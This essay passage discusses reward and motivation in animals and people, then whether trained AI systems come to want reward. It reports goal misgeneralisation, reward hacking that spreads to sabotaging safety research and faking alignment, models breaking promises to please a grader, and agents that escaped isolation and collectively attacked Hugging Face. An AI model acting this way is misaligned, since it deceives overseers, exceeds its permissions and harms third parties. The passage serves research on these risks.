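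Vamplew, Smith and colleagues reply in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) that calling a squirrel's reward "survival" doesn't explain how that reward works or help anyone build a machine that behaves like a squirrel. They also find the pebble collector alarming because it resembles a well-known thought experiment about an AI that uses up the world's resources to make paperclips. Herbert Roitblat complains in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) that the hypothesis is too vague to mean much. He adds that its defenders offer no specific evidence and mostly point out that known abilities are consistent with it.

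If almost any reward would produce intelligence, reward also can't explain why minds differ. A squirrel and a forester live in the same wood and both get hungry, but only the forester learns to talk. Silver and colleagues could answer that a squirrel's brain has less capacity, which is surely right, but then the forester's brain explains more of his ability to talk than his hunger does.

### Whether one number can express every task

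Vamplew and colleagues also doubt that a single number can stand for hunger, thirst, pain and the wish for company all at once. The simplest way to combine such things is to add them up with fixed weights, and this can miss good compromises. Suppose a mother can choose among three jobs, which she scores for pay and for time with her children:

| Job | Pay | Time with children | Total with equal weights |
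|---|---|---|---|
| City bank | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Unpaid volunteering | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Part-time teaching | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Teaching loses with equal weights, and any other weights raise the score of one of the extremes. Yet many mothers would choose teaching. A defender of reward can score the jobs differently, for example by counting only the lower of the two numbers. Over a lifetime, such a reward would depend on how much pay and family time a mother had already had. This dependence on the past isn't a serious problem for bodily needs, because the body tracks how full or thirsty it is, and Keramati and Gutkin's formula turns several needs into one reward. The objection rules out a simple weighted sum of drives, but not every single-number reward.

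Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved that some tasks can't be captured by any reward that depends only on the present situation and action. One example is a robot on a grid that must always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. The reason is easier to see in a smaller case, where a robot walks through two rooms, turns left or right in each, and must turn left in exactly one. There are four possible rewards, one for each turn in each room. The two correct plans (left then right, and right then left) together collect each reward once, and so do the two incorrect plans (left twice, and right twice). Both pairs therefore get the same total, so the correct plans can't both get more than the incorrect ones.

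The difficulty disappears if the robot remembers its first turn and the reward can depend on that memory. People have memories, so the proof limits the textbook theory more than it limits explanations of people. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) shows when the same kind of reward can express other kinds of tasks, including tasks about what an agent could do, such as always being able to return home.

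Abel and colleagues leave open whether reward can produce the right kind of thinking as well as the right behaviour. A student who has memorised a proof, for example, can get the same marks as one who understands it.

### Evolution and learning within a lifetime

In *reward is not enough*, a post replying to Silver and colleagues, Byrnes complains that they don't clearly separate evolution from learning within a lifetime. If evolution counts as a learner whose reward is reproductive success, then reward obviously produced perception and language, and their claim is trivial. If they mean that one reward signal trains an individual brain to do everything it does, Byrnes thinks they are mostly wrong.

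One of his arguments is about wishful thinking. A camper wakes to see a huge spider running towards him. Suppose the fright adjusted every part of his brain to make such frights rarer. He might learn to zip up his tent, but he might also learn not to notice spiders. To avoid this, the parts of the brain that work out what is there have to learn from something other than how pleasant the answer is, such as their errors in predicting sensory input.

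His other argument is about birdsong. A young bird should find it rewarding to sing well, so that it repeats the movements that sounded right. But the worse it sings, the more it needs to practise instead of looking for food, so practice should be most rewarding when it sings badly. The bird's brain meets both needs by sending different signals to different areas. One reader objected that a bird with a large brain and plenty of time could work out for itself that practice is worthwhile, which is perhaps true, but real birds have neither.

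Silver and colleagues also allow an agent to learn by prediction, as a means of getting more reward later. Byrnes has few objections to that version. It amounts to saying that reward is enough when combined with whatever else the agent needs, and those other requirements are the interesting part for an account of human thought.

### Rats and mice that learned without reward

In 1930 the psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik ran hungry rats through a 14-junction maze once a day. Some rats found food at the end every time, some never did, and a third group found none until day 11. By day 12 this third group was doing as well as the rats that had found food from the start, according to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*. Tolman and Honzik concluded that the rats had learned the layout without reward but used that knowledge only once there was food to reach.

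Simple temporal-difference learning does not easily explain a jump this sudden. Value spreads back from the food by only one junction per run, so it would reach the first junction 14 runs later, not the next day. Versions of the algorithm that also give credit to earlier steps learn faster, but they would strengthen any wrong turns the rat had made on its way to the food.

Even so, the maze was not completely free of reward. Rats that found no food still improved somewhat, possibly because the experimenter lifted them out when they reached the end. A follower of Hull could say that being lifted out was a small reward that built the habit, and that the food then made the rats more motivated to act on it.

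A recent study of mice, *Unsupervised pretraining in biological neural networks* (Zhong, Baptista and colleagues, 2025), is harder to explain in this way. Mice ran on a ball through two virtual corridors with different wall patterns, such as leaves in one and circles in the other. One group was thirsty and could get water in one of the corridors. After about two weeks, these mice licked in that corridor before the water came. Another group ran through the same corridors for a similar time but never got water there.

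The researchers recorded between 20,000 and 90,000 neurons at a time in the visual cortex. In both rewarded and unrewarded mice, many more cells in one part of the visual cortex began to respond differently to the two corridors. Mice that had run between striped walls did not show this change, so being in virtual reality did not cause it. Only the mice that got water developed a signal predicting the water, in a different part of the visual cortex. The main comparison was small, with four rewarded mice and nine unrewarded ones.

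Zhong and colleagues then tested whether the unrewarded experience was useful. Eleven new mice ran through the textured corridors for ten days without a water reward, seven ran through striped ones, and five had neither experience. All of them then learned to get water in one textured corridor. The mice that already knew the textures could tell the corridors apart on the first day they had to lick for water, while the others could not. By the end of the five-day course, all three groups did well.

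Running may have been pleasant, but the mice could run equally well in both corridors, so pleasure couldn't have taught them to tell the two apart. Their brains had learned to distinguish leaves from circles before the difference mattered. Telling textures apart is much simpler than designing a bridge, but people may learn a great deal this way. A child who walks past the same shops every day can find the chemist when she first needs it.

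### Chomsky on Skinner

In *Verbal Behavior* (1957), the psychologist B. F. Skinner tried to explain speech by reinforcement. In a 1959 review that became more famous than the book, the linguist Noam Chomsky argued that Skinner's terms had clear meanings for a rat in a box but lost them when Skinner applied them to people. Skinner says, for example, that somebody who looks at a painting and says "Dutch" is responding to something about the painting. But the same person might have said that it clashed with the wallpaper, or asked whether a friend remembered last summer's camping trip. A psychologist can identify the property behind each remark only after hearing it, so the theory doesn't predict what anyone will say.

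Skinner also said that a writer can be reinforced by readers who live long after the writer's death. Chomsky answered that something that never reaches the writer isn't a reward in the sense used in the rat experiments.

Chomsky pointed out that children pick up much language from other children, strangers and television, without anyone carefully rewarding them. They soon understand and produce sentences they have never heard. In 1970 Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon studied what parents approve of in their children's speech. When a girl called Eve said of her mother, "He a girl", her mother told her that was right. Parents in the study tended to correct false statements, even grammatical ones, and to accept true ones with bad grammar. If this approval shaped how children speak, they should grow up truthful but with poor grammar, yet most learn to speak grammatically.

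Silver and colleagues trace their view of language to Skinner's behaviourism, but say that their agents can build up an internal state, which makes it harder to apply all of Chomsky's criticism of Skinner to them. They stress that language is useful, since a child who understands "danger" can avoid being hurt, and one who can ask for food gets fed. They also think that predicting text may not be enough to learn how to sell a car or calm an angry rival. This is a good account of why people use language and perhaps of how they get better at persuasion. But a child who gets her milk by saying "me want milk" still goes on to learn "I want some milk". Chomsky thought that much of what explains this is innate, but AI models learn grammar mainly by predicting text, so a child may also learn it partly by predicting what people will say next.

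### What people want and think about during the day

Drives might supply most of what people think about, even if they don't produce the ability to think. Wilhelm Hofmann, Roy Baumeister and colleagues reported a study in 2012 in which 205 adults in Germany carried a device that signalled seven times a day for a week. At each signal, participants noted any desire they felt or had just felt, recording 7,827 in total. They often wanted to eat, drink, sleep, use media, relax or see other people. They reported sexual desire much less often, although it could be strong.

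This is good evidence that bodily needs remain a large part of what comfortable people want. But the researchers asked about desires, so we can't use their figures to estimate what share of all thoughts is about needs. An engineer checking a calculation might have reported wanting coffee, and the study would not have recorded that she had spent the past hour thinking about steel.

Terri Fisher and colleagues counted thoughts more directly, also in 2012. They gave 283 American students a clicker to press whenever they thought about one topic, which was sex for some students, food for others and sleep for the rest. These were the medians per day:

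| | Sex | Food | Sleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 19 | 18 | 11 |
| Women | 10 | 15 | 8.5 |

The counts varied widely between individuals, with one man clicking 388 times a day for sex and another only once. The three medians for men add up to 48 thoughts a day, though this is only a rough guide because different students counted each topic. If each thought lasted a minute, the three topics would fill about 5 per cent of a sixteen-hour day. Carrying a clicker probably makes people think about the topic more often, but they may also fail to notice some thoughts or not click for them. The counts also exclude indirect influence, since a student choosing a shirt for a party may have sex in mind without noticing it.

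People also generally rate finding a sexual partner among their least important aims, and rate caring for their family and keeping their partner as the most important. Ahra Ko, Douglas Kenrick and colleagues reported this in 2020 from surveys of more than 7,000 people in 27 societies. Men, students and single people cared more than others about finding a partner, but even they rated family care higher.

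This counts against the popular idea that most human striving is really about sex, but not against innate rewards in general, because caring for one's children may depend on them just as much. People may also say that family matters most because everyone around them admires that answer.

### What testosterone changed and what it didn't

An experiment that changes a drive can show what else changes with it. The Testosterone Trials, a group of linked studies in the United States, did this with 790 men aged 65 or over who had low testosterone. The researchers randomly assigned each man to use testosterone gel or a placebo gel for a year, and neither he nor the staff treating him knew which one he was using.

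In 2016, Peter Snyder and colleagues reported that testosterone raised sexual desire scores among 470 men by about 3 points more than the placebo did, on a 33-point scale. A year later, Susan Resnick and colleagues reported on 493 men with some age-related memory decline. When the men tried to recall short stories after a delay, those on testosterone scored 0.07 points lower on a 50-point scale than those on the placebo. The margin of error ran from 0.92 points lower to 0.79 higher, so the trial could have missed a small effect but probably not a large one. Testosterone also did not clearly improve visual memory, spatial ability or the ability to plan and switch between tasks.

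Le Moëne and Ågmo note that men and male rats need testosterone for sexual behaviour, but that the amount in their blood doesn't predict how intense that behaviour is. The men in the trials started with low levels, which may be why extra testosterone had an effect.

The trials therefore suggest that a drive can become stronger in an old man without much change in how well he remembers or reasons. They don't show that his thoughts stayed the same, because a man with more desire may spend more time thinking about his wife, and a memory test would not detect that.

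They also can't measure what the drive had done over the previous sixty years. Suppose a girl takes up the piano because she has a crush on her teacher, and at 65 she still plays beautifully, long after the crush has ended. Removing her sexual desire then would not take away her playing, but without the crush she might never have learned. Small effects can also add up over a lifetime. If a drive shifts ten minutes a day from one activity to another, that comes to about 3,000 hours over fifty years, which is enough to learn a difficult language.

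People with Kallmann syndrome could provide a better test of these lifelong effects. The syndrome is present from birth and usually prevents puberty from starting or finishing without hormone treatment, and some people are diagnosed only as adults. Researchers could compare people who began treatment at fourteen with people who began at thirty. If the sexual drive mainly influences what people practise, the late starters should know less about courtship and perhaps more about whatever they did instead, but reason equally well. The comparison would have to account for social life, which also differs for a teenager who looks much younger than his classmates.

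## Whether trained systems come to want what they were rewarded for

When AI developers train a system by reward, they run a version of an experiment that nobody can run on people, which is to choose a child's innate rewards and see what the adult wants thirty years later. Suppose they reward a household robot for putting rubbish in the bin. It might come to want a clean floor, the reward itself, or something that went along with both, such as a full bin. Many predictions about what trained systems will want began as analogies with people, and researchers disagree about which analogy to use.

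### Evolution or upbringing

Training a machine might resemble evolution shaping the human species, or it might resemble a lifetime of rewards shaping one person.

| | Machine training | Evolution | Upbringing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as success | The training objective | Passing on genes | The innate reward function |
| What changes | Connections in a network | Genes, over many generations | Connections in one brain |
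| What comes out | A model and its goals | People with innate rewards | An adult with learned values |

Evolution selected for leaving as many copies of one's genes as possible, but hardly anyone aims to do that. People do often want what their innate rewards favoured, such as good food and the company of friends. So a developer who hopes an AI will care about whatever earned it reward has more reason for optimism if training is more like upbringing than like evolution.

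### The argument from evolution

Eliezer Yudkowsky is a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. In blog essays from 2007, he stressed that people act on the desires evolution gave them and don't try to maximise their number of descendants. By 2022 he cited this as a reason to expect that training would fail to give AI systems the goals their developers intended. He and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, repeat the argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), the book's thesis is that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it.

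The argument has five steps:

1. Natural selection favoured one thing in our ancestors, which was passing on more of their genes than their rivals did.
2. It produced people who want other things, such as sweet food and sex, because these usually led to surviving children.
3. Once people were clever enough to invent new options, they could get what they wanted without the calories or the children. They made contraceptives and sucralose, a sweetener with almost no calories.
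4. Machine training also favours whatever scores well, without directly choosing what the system wants.
5. A trained AI will therefore probably want things that merely went along with a high score, and a very capable AI will find ways of getting them that its developers never intended.

The book argues, in the economist Robin Hanson's paraphrase (*If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, 2025), that knowing how evolution or training produced a mind tells us little about what that mind will want in new circumstances. For example, it would have been very hard to foresee that people would like ice cream, or that peacocks would like giant colourful tails.

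The argument depends mostly on its fourth step. Yudkowsky defended this step in 2022 by calling evolution the only known case of its kind. He added that human abilities extended as far as landing on the Moon, but the pursuit of genetic success did not extend with them. Alex Turner, who blogs as TurnTrout, quotes both passages to dispute them.

### Objections from Pope and Turner

Quintin Pope, who proposed shard theory with Turner, thinks the argument compares the wrong things. Evolution changes genes, and genes set up a brain's learning process, much as a programmer's code sets up the training of a network. Evolution doesn't adjust what a particular person has learned, because each child has to start again. So a hunter-gatherer and an office worker are two learners with different experiences, whereas the worry about AI concerns a single learner that behaves well in training and then meets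 something new. Pope thinks the difference between ancient and modern desires is almost no evidence of how such a learner would behave.

People learn to like ice cream within their own lifetimes by being rewarded for eating it, much as the baby in shard theory's main example learned to like juice. Pope concludes that developers should not reward an AI for bad actions. He also points out that evolution could not have made our ancestors want genetic fitness, because they had no concept of it, whereas a language model has been trained on a great deal of text about human values before anyone rewards it.

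Turner adds that upbringing supplies far more evidence than evolution does, because our species evolved once, while billions of people have grown up with slightly different rewards and experiences. Brains differ from language models, but both learn through many small corrections. Turner thinks nearly every problem with comparing training to upbringing is worse when training is compared to evolution.

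These objections work better for ice cream than for contraception. A couple who use a condom are doing what their innate rewards favour. The mismatch with evolution is in the reward function, which rewards sex but not conception. Developers can make the same kind of mistake when they write a reward, so evolution is still a fair comparison for that step. Pope also accepts that his advice is hard to follow. Many AI systems learn from a reward function that is itself a trained model, and nobody knows exactly what it will score highly.

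The evolution argument may also exaggerate how badly things turned out. Millidge emphasises that most people still want sex, and most still want children. But the United Nations estimated in 2022 that about two thirds of people live in countries where women have fewer than 2.1 children on average, roughly the number that keeps a population steady. Few men try to become sperm donors, although it would be an easy way to have many children. So evolution gave most people a love of children but little interest in how many copies of their genes exist. A developer who wanted an AI to care about people might accept a similar result, at least until the AI could find a way to satisfy its desires without helping people, as contraception lets people have sex without having children.

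### Reward as a cause and not an aim

Yudkowsky's example shows that a process can select for something without producing minds that want it. Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* applies the same point to reward. In one example, a trainer presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. As with the baby and the juice, the reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and those computations are about rubbish and bins.

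Later the robot learns that the button exists and that pressing it would produce reward. It could seize the button, but its training has never strengthened thoughts about doing that. If it wants rubbish to end up in bins, it even has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing the button would gradually train it to keep doing so and ignore the rubbish.

Textbook theorems prove that certain learners end up with whatever behaviour earns the most reward, but only if the learner tries every possible action. In Turner's example, a learner that met this condition would have to travel to the other side of the world to take cocaine if that was where the drug was. Real learners don't meet the condition. Most people never try cocaine, so they never come to want it, and a real robot that tried everything once would soon destroy itself.

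Training selects for systems that get a lot of reward. Turner argues that this favours systems that want something that always accompanies reward just as strongly as systems that want reward itself. Suppose a robot earns reward only at the exit of a maze, and the exit is the only red object there. Training then favours robots that seek the exit, or red objects, as much as robots that seek reward.

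Turner limited the claim to learners that strengthen successful actions, and excluded those that search through possible futures for the most reward. He accepts that AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a reward-maximising planner, would seize control of its reward. The pseudonymous writer Gwern has argued that there are many more exceptions, and that a broad range of learning algorithms do aim at reward, according to *When is reward ever the optimization target*. Whether a planner is an exception depends more on whether it ranks its plans by the reward they would bring or by what they would change in the world. The ability to plan is not enough, since people plan and many would refuse the experience machine.

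What a system knows before training also affects what it comes to want. Turner once argued that a system would develop its main goals before it had any thoughts about reward, much as children come to love their friends long before they learn about the brain's reward system. Turner has since withdrawn this argument for language models, which read about rewards, and about AI systems that chase them, before they receive any. If a model thinks about what a checker will like and then scores well, training can strengthen that way of thinking.

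Turner still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a system that mainly wants reward. He distinguishes wanting the reward signal from finding an unintended way to do a task, such as writing a program that recognises the test questions and prints the expected answers. People call both "reward hacking", but he thinks nearly all known cases are unintended solutions. He cites an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic gradually led a model towards rewriting its own reward function. The model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

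Turner has also specified what would prove him wrong. Ordinary reinforcement learning would have to make a system prefer getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward, more than 70 per cent of the time and in varied situations. The system would also have to try to influence the reward signal.

### The coin at the end of the level

A trained system can learn to pursue something that merely accompanied its reward. In a 2022 experiment, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles. They rewarded the agent for reaching a coin, which was always at the far right of the level during training. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the right-hand end.

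This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system in a new situation pursues a goal that coincided with the rewarded one only during training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) lists this case among the famous examples of machines that behave correctly for the wrong reasons. It supports Yudkowsky's point that skills can carry over when aims don't. It also fits Turner's point about the maze, since running right had earned reward as reliably as seeking the coin.

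The agent may not have had a goal, in the sense of an outcome it represented, but just a habit of moving right, like the commuter who drove to his old office. The researchers could reduce the problem by moving the coin in some of the training levels, but only because they had already thought of the difference between coins and right-hand walls. Developers of a system that does thousands of kinds of task are unlikely to think of every such difference.

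In another game from the same study, the agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest needed a key. Keys were scarce in training, and when the researchers later supplied plenty, the agent tended to collect more than it needed. Rigoli thinks people turn means into ends in a similar way.

### When the reward confuses means with ends

A machine can also treat a means as an end because the people who reward it have mixed the two up. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) begins with Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. Her AI assistant might conclude that she enjoys vegetables and cook them more often. But if she dislikes them and eats them only to be healthy, it should look for healthier ice cream instead.

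Their formal example has three situations. The agent spends most of its time in an ordinary one that scores 0. Occasionally it reaches a stepping stone, which scores -1. It can then stay there or go on to the real goal, which gives a large reward and sends it back to the ordinary situation.

A robotic rescue boat, for instance, might wait in harbour for an average of 100 days before a call comes. It then loses 1 point for spending a day crossing rough seas, and earns 20 the next day for rescuing someone. A full round takes 102 days on average and earns 19 points, or about 0.19 a day. The worst the boat can do is stay out in rough seas for ever, losing a point a day.

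Now suppose the developers learn the boat's reward from people's preferences. People would rather see the boat crossing rough seas than waiting in harbour, because the crossing leads to a rescue. Counting what usually follows, they value the crossing 18.6 points more than waiting. The last column of the table shows a reward that is 93 per cent correct and 7 per cent based on these estimates.

| Situation | True reward | Worth, counting what follows | Mixed reward |
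|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting in harbour | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Crossing rough seas | −1 | 18.6 | 0.37 |
| Rescuing someone | 20 | 19.8 | 20.0 |

Under the mixed reward, staying in rough seas earns 0.37 points a day, while the full round earns 0.20. A boat that maximises this reward will go out once, stay there and never rescue anyone.

Marklund and colleagues prove that even a slight mixture leads to the worst possible result if the goal is valuable enough and the agent can reach it only rarely. They also show how developers could end up with such a reward. Developers commonly ask people to choose between short clips of behaviour, and assume that people judge only the reward within each clip. If people also count what they expect to happen next, and each clip contains a single step, this method learns the value function instead of the reward function.

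In a 2018 study by Borja Ibarz and colleagues, agents learned to play video games from human feedback. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent had to climb a ladder on its way to a key. It climbed to the top rung and stayed there, because the learned reward kept giving it points for being close to success.

Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people who wash their hands compulsively. A human therapist might first ask a patient to wait one minute before washing, then gradually lengthen the wait. An AI that learned its reward from therapists' choices might earn points for the one-minute exercise itself. It could then earn more by repeating that exercise forever than by curing the patient, who would stop coming. Similarly, an AI whose task was to shut itself down might earn points for each step towards shutting down, and stay on to keep earning them.

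The proofs cover only the example with three situations, and a therapy company would surely notice patients who never got better. Still, the problem differs from the one in CoinRun, where the reward was correct but the agent learned the wrong goal. The rescue boat learns exactly what its reward favours, so a more capable learner would get stuck more reliably.

### Cheating that spreads

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) summarises a study that researchers at Anthropic reported in November 2025, in which models that learned to cheat on coding tasks also began to sabotage safety research, reason about harmful goals and only pretend to accept their training. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) adds that the models cooperated with other people's malicious goals. These effects are much wider than a desire to pass programming tests, which is all we would expect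 if reward simply made a system want whatever earned it.

The coding tasks had not rewarded any of this other misconduct. The Anthropic researchers found that they could largely prevent it by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable, although the model still learned to cheat. The reward was the same with either set of instructions, so its effect must have depended on how the model interpreted what it was doing. Children also learn different things from bluffing in a card game and lying to their parents, even if both succeed. The instructions may have mattered because the model had learned from human writing what sort of character cheats.

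Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B, a model whose weights anyone can download. They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so that cheating paid better than solving the problem properly. They then looked for misconduct elsewhere. In one scenario, the model worked for a trading firm and could gain influence by inventing a violation and blaming a colleague. Models that had learned to cheat behaved worse than models that had not, and permission to cheat during training again prevented most of the difference. (Another team found no measurable benefit from such permission in the models it tested, so the remedy may not work everywhere.)

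Jose and Stastny also tried to change the model's beliefs before it learned to cheat. They trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that described cheating as a useful way for developers to find flaws in their tests. The model then described cheating favorably, even when the researchers argued with it. But after it learned to cheat, its misconduct scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models that had never seen the documents. A model's stated beliefs can therefore be reassuring even when it learns something quite different from its rewards.

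### Working for the grader

Wider misconduct doesn't show whether a model is aiming at its score. A model that wants to help and a model that wants a high score will behave alike as long as the grader, the automatic process that scores answers, rewards helping. Højmark and colleagues separated these two motives by changing what models believed about the grader.

Researchers trained two copies of the same model on opposite sets of invented documents. One set said that the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while the leaders of the AI company OpenAI preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task. The researchers ran this experiment on early and late versions of o3, a 2025 OpenAI model, taken from a training run that included no safety training.

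| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader favoured finishing | Broke the promise when the grader favoured honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the late version was much more likely to side with the grader against its developers. To check the method, the researchers had deliberately trained other models to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leaders, and the method correctly identified whom each model was trying to please. Training a different OpenAI model to cheat raised its average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points.

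Højmark and colleagues also describe Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 reasoned about graders more as training went on, even when it wrote nothing about them. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward.

These results seriously challenge the idea that reward rarely becomes an aim, at least for models that understand how people score them. They don't yet meet Turner's test, because the o3 versions that broke their promises still completed the task. A conversation the researchers chose as an illustration comes closer. A user asked for an odd number, but a visible note indicated that the grader would reward an even one, and the model chose to satisfy the grader. The method also can't show whether a model wants a high score for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes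 to itself.

### What the Hugging Face agents wanted

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on cybersecurity tasks, some of which were impossible by mistake. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) studied the agents' messages and written reasoning. METR, the evaluation organisation where Wijk and Cotra work, published it in August.

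Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to know how the scorer worked, and were less interested in stealing answers. Of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in task solutions or records of other attempts. Learning about the scorer was the main motive for about 60 per cent, and finding solutions or records for about 30 per cent. But the researchers used AI systems to classify the motives and had no time to check the results carefully, and they thought the two main motives were often hard to tell apart.

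The agents had already found a way to produce the answers their tasks required, but they kept looking because they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained those answers. OpenAI had apparently not built such a check, so the agents were trying to satisfy a requirement they had imagined. If Byrnes is right about approval, people do something similar when they act well for an audience that isn't there. But an agent's reasoning about a scorer is not evidence that it feels anything like pride.

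This incident doesn't meet Turner's test either. Agents given impossible tasks could not finish them honestly, so they never had to choose between completing a task and getting a good score. Many recognised that the attack was outside their assignment, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did.

The wish for a high score also doesn't explain everything the agents did. Some ran experiments that would probably ruin their own attempts, to get information for the others. Of the 100 agents, 21 gave helping the group as a reason for joining the attack. An agent that cared only about its own score would normally have no reason to make such a sacrifice, though one agent considering it reasoned that its own utility was "maybe already near zero".

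## Human-like thinking in models trained on human text

Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were willing to ruin their own attempts in order to help the group, which a desire for a high score does not explain. They may have learned this behavior from people. Before reward training, a language model learns to predict a vast amount of human writing, much of it about people who help, envy or deceive one another.

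### From predicting people to playing a character

Suppose a model has to predict the next line of a story in which a man who has not eaten for two days finds a wallet. It will predict better if it has learned that hunger makes people irritable, keeps their minds on food and tempts them to take things. It can learn this without needing food itself, much as a novelist who has never gone hungry can learn it from books.

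In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) call the characters that a model learns to imitate "personas". In a story that one model helped write, Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue such a story sensibly, the model has to track what Linda knows and what David wants, although the job is of no use to the model.

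Later training picks one character from this large cast. Developers format conversations as dialogues between a user and an assistant, and they reward some of the assistant's answers more than others. Each rewarded answer is evidence about what sort of character the assistant is. According to Marks and colleagues, training on that answer makes the model more likely to write other things such a character would write.

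This would explain some odd results. Researchers trained a model to put security holes in computer code, and it began to write that it wanted to harm people. Another model learned to use old-fashioned names for birds and then wrote that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the 1880s. A writer who uses those bird names probably lived at that time.

Some made-up numbers show how one example could change so much. Suppose the model starts with a 95 per cent probability that the assistant is well-meaning and a 5 per cent probability that it is malicious. Suppose also that a well-meaning assistant would add a security hole unasked 1 per cent of the time, and a malicious one half the time. By Bayes' rule, a single example of this raises the probability of malice from 5 to about 72 per cent. But if the user has asked for insecure code, perhaps for a class on security, either kind of assistant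 would write it, so the probability stays at 5 per cent. This may be why models that had permission to cheat in training mostly didn't go on to other misconduct. Marks and colleagues think the claim that later training does only this sort of updating is too strong.

Models also sometimes write as though they had a human body. Claude, Anthropic's model, explained people's craving for sugar by referring to "our ancestors". A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it was wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. Developers seem to have had no reason to reward either remark, but a human character might make both.

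Researchers have also found a pattern of activity inside models that separates the assistant from other characters. The pattern exists before the later training, when it seems to represent helpful people. So the later training appears to have selected a character the model could already play.

### Predicting what people choose

If models learn human patterns of reasoning from text, they should be able to predict people's decisions. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* with a model they called Centaur. They trained Llama 3.1 70B further on 160 psychology experiments rewritten as plain text, covering more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. They left Llama's own connections unchanged and added new ones equal to 0.15 per cent of the original number.

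They then compared Centaur with Llama and with models that psychologists had built for particular tasks. The table shows the models' scores, converted into the typical probability that each model gave to the choice a person actually made.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| A familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
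| A gambling task with three options instead of two | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logic questions | 19% | 15% | none available |

Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. Llama, which had no special training on the experiments, predicted new participants' choices about as well as the specialised models did. This suggests that ordinary text contains a good deal of information about how people choose.

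But predicting a person's next choice is easier than behaving like that person. You can usually predict which bread a shopper will buy by guessing the same one as last week, but you will learn nothing about why the shopper sometimes switches. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) therefore let Centaur make its own series of choices without showing it what a person had done.

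In one task, the first of two options paid out 80 per cent of the time and the second 20 per cent, and the odds swapped after 50 rounds. People usually switch a few rounds after such a change. Centaur switched only weakly on average, and in some runs it kept choosing the first option to the end. Llama behaved more like a normal learner, even though it was worse at predicting a simulated learner's choices. In a card-sorting test absent from its training data, Centaur stuck to old rules and lost track of correct ones much more often than people do.

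The two teams disagree about how closely Centaur matches people on another gambling task. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur, playing alone, scored about the same as people (54.1 against 52.8) and explored unfamiliar options to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues examined how choices changed from round to round and found that Centaur did not share people's tendency to explore more when they have more rounds left to use what they find. Different ways of choosing can produce similar scores, so the second analysis is more informative about reasoning.

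Centaur also seems to rely heavily on people's earlier choices. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025) describes a test on the four tasks that Centaur predicted best, in which researchers replaced the instructions with an order to answer "J" every time. Instead of J, Centaur went on predicting the choices people had made under the original instructions, and it still beat the specialised models on all four tasks. It did better with the original instructions, so it wasn't entirely ignoring them. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* likewise attributes much of Centaur's advantage to patterns in the order of people's choices.

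Centaur also lacks some basic human limits. O'Grady (2025) reports in *Science* that critics pointed out it could recall far more digits than people can and respond much faster. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur specifies no mechanisms of thought, so it cannot become a theory of the mind however well it predicts behavior.

Even if Centaur reaches its answers differently from people, it may still be a useful stand-in for them in some experiments for developing theories. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents developed theories from fifty experiments in which Centaur simulated the participants. The researchers then checked the theories against ten experiments with people, and report that such theories can carry over.

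### Similar concepts and different mistakes

Models also sort objects much as people do. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (2025), Changde Du, Huiguang He and colleagues repeatedly asked models which of three objects was the odd one out. From 4.7 million answers about 1,854 objects, they derived 66 dimensions that summarised the models' judgements. Most were easy to interpret, and they grouped objects in ways that resembled human categories. A model can apparently learn from human writing and pictures that a wolf is more like a dog than a ladder, without ever encountering a wolf.

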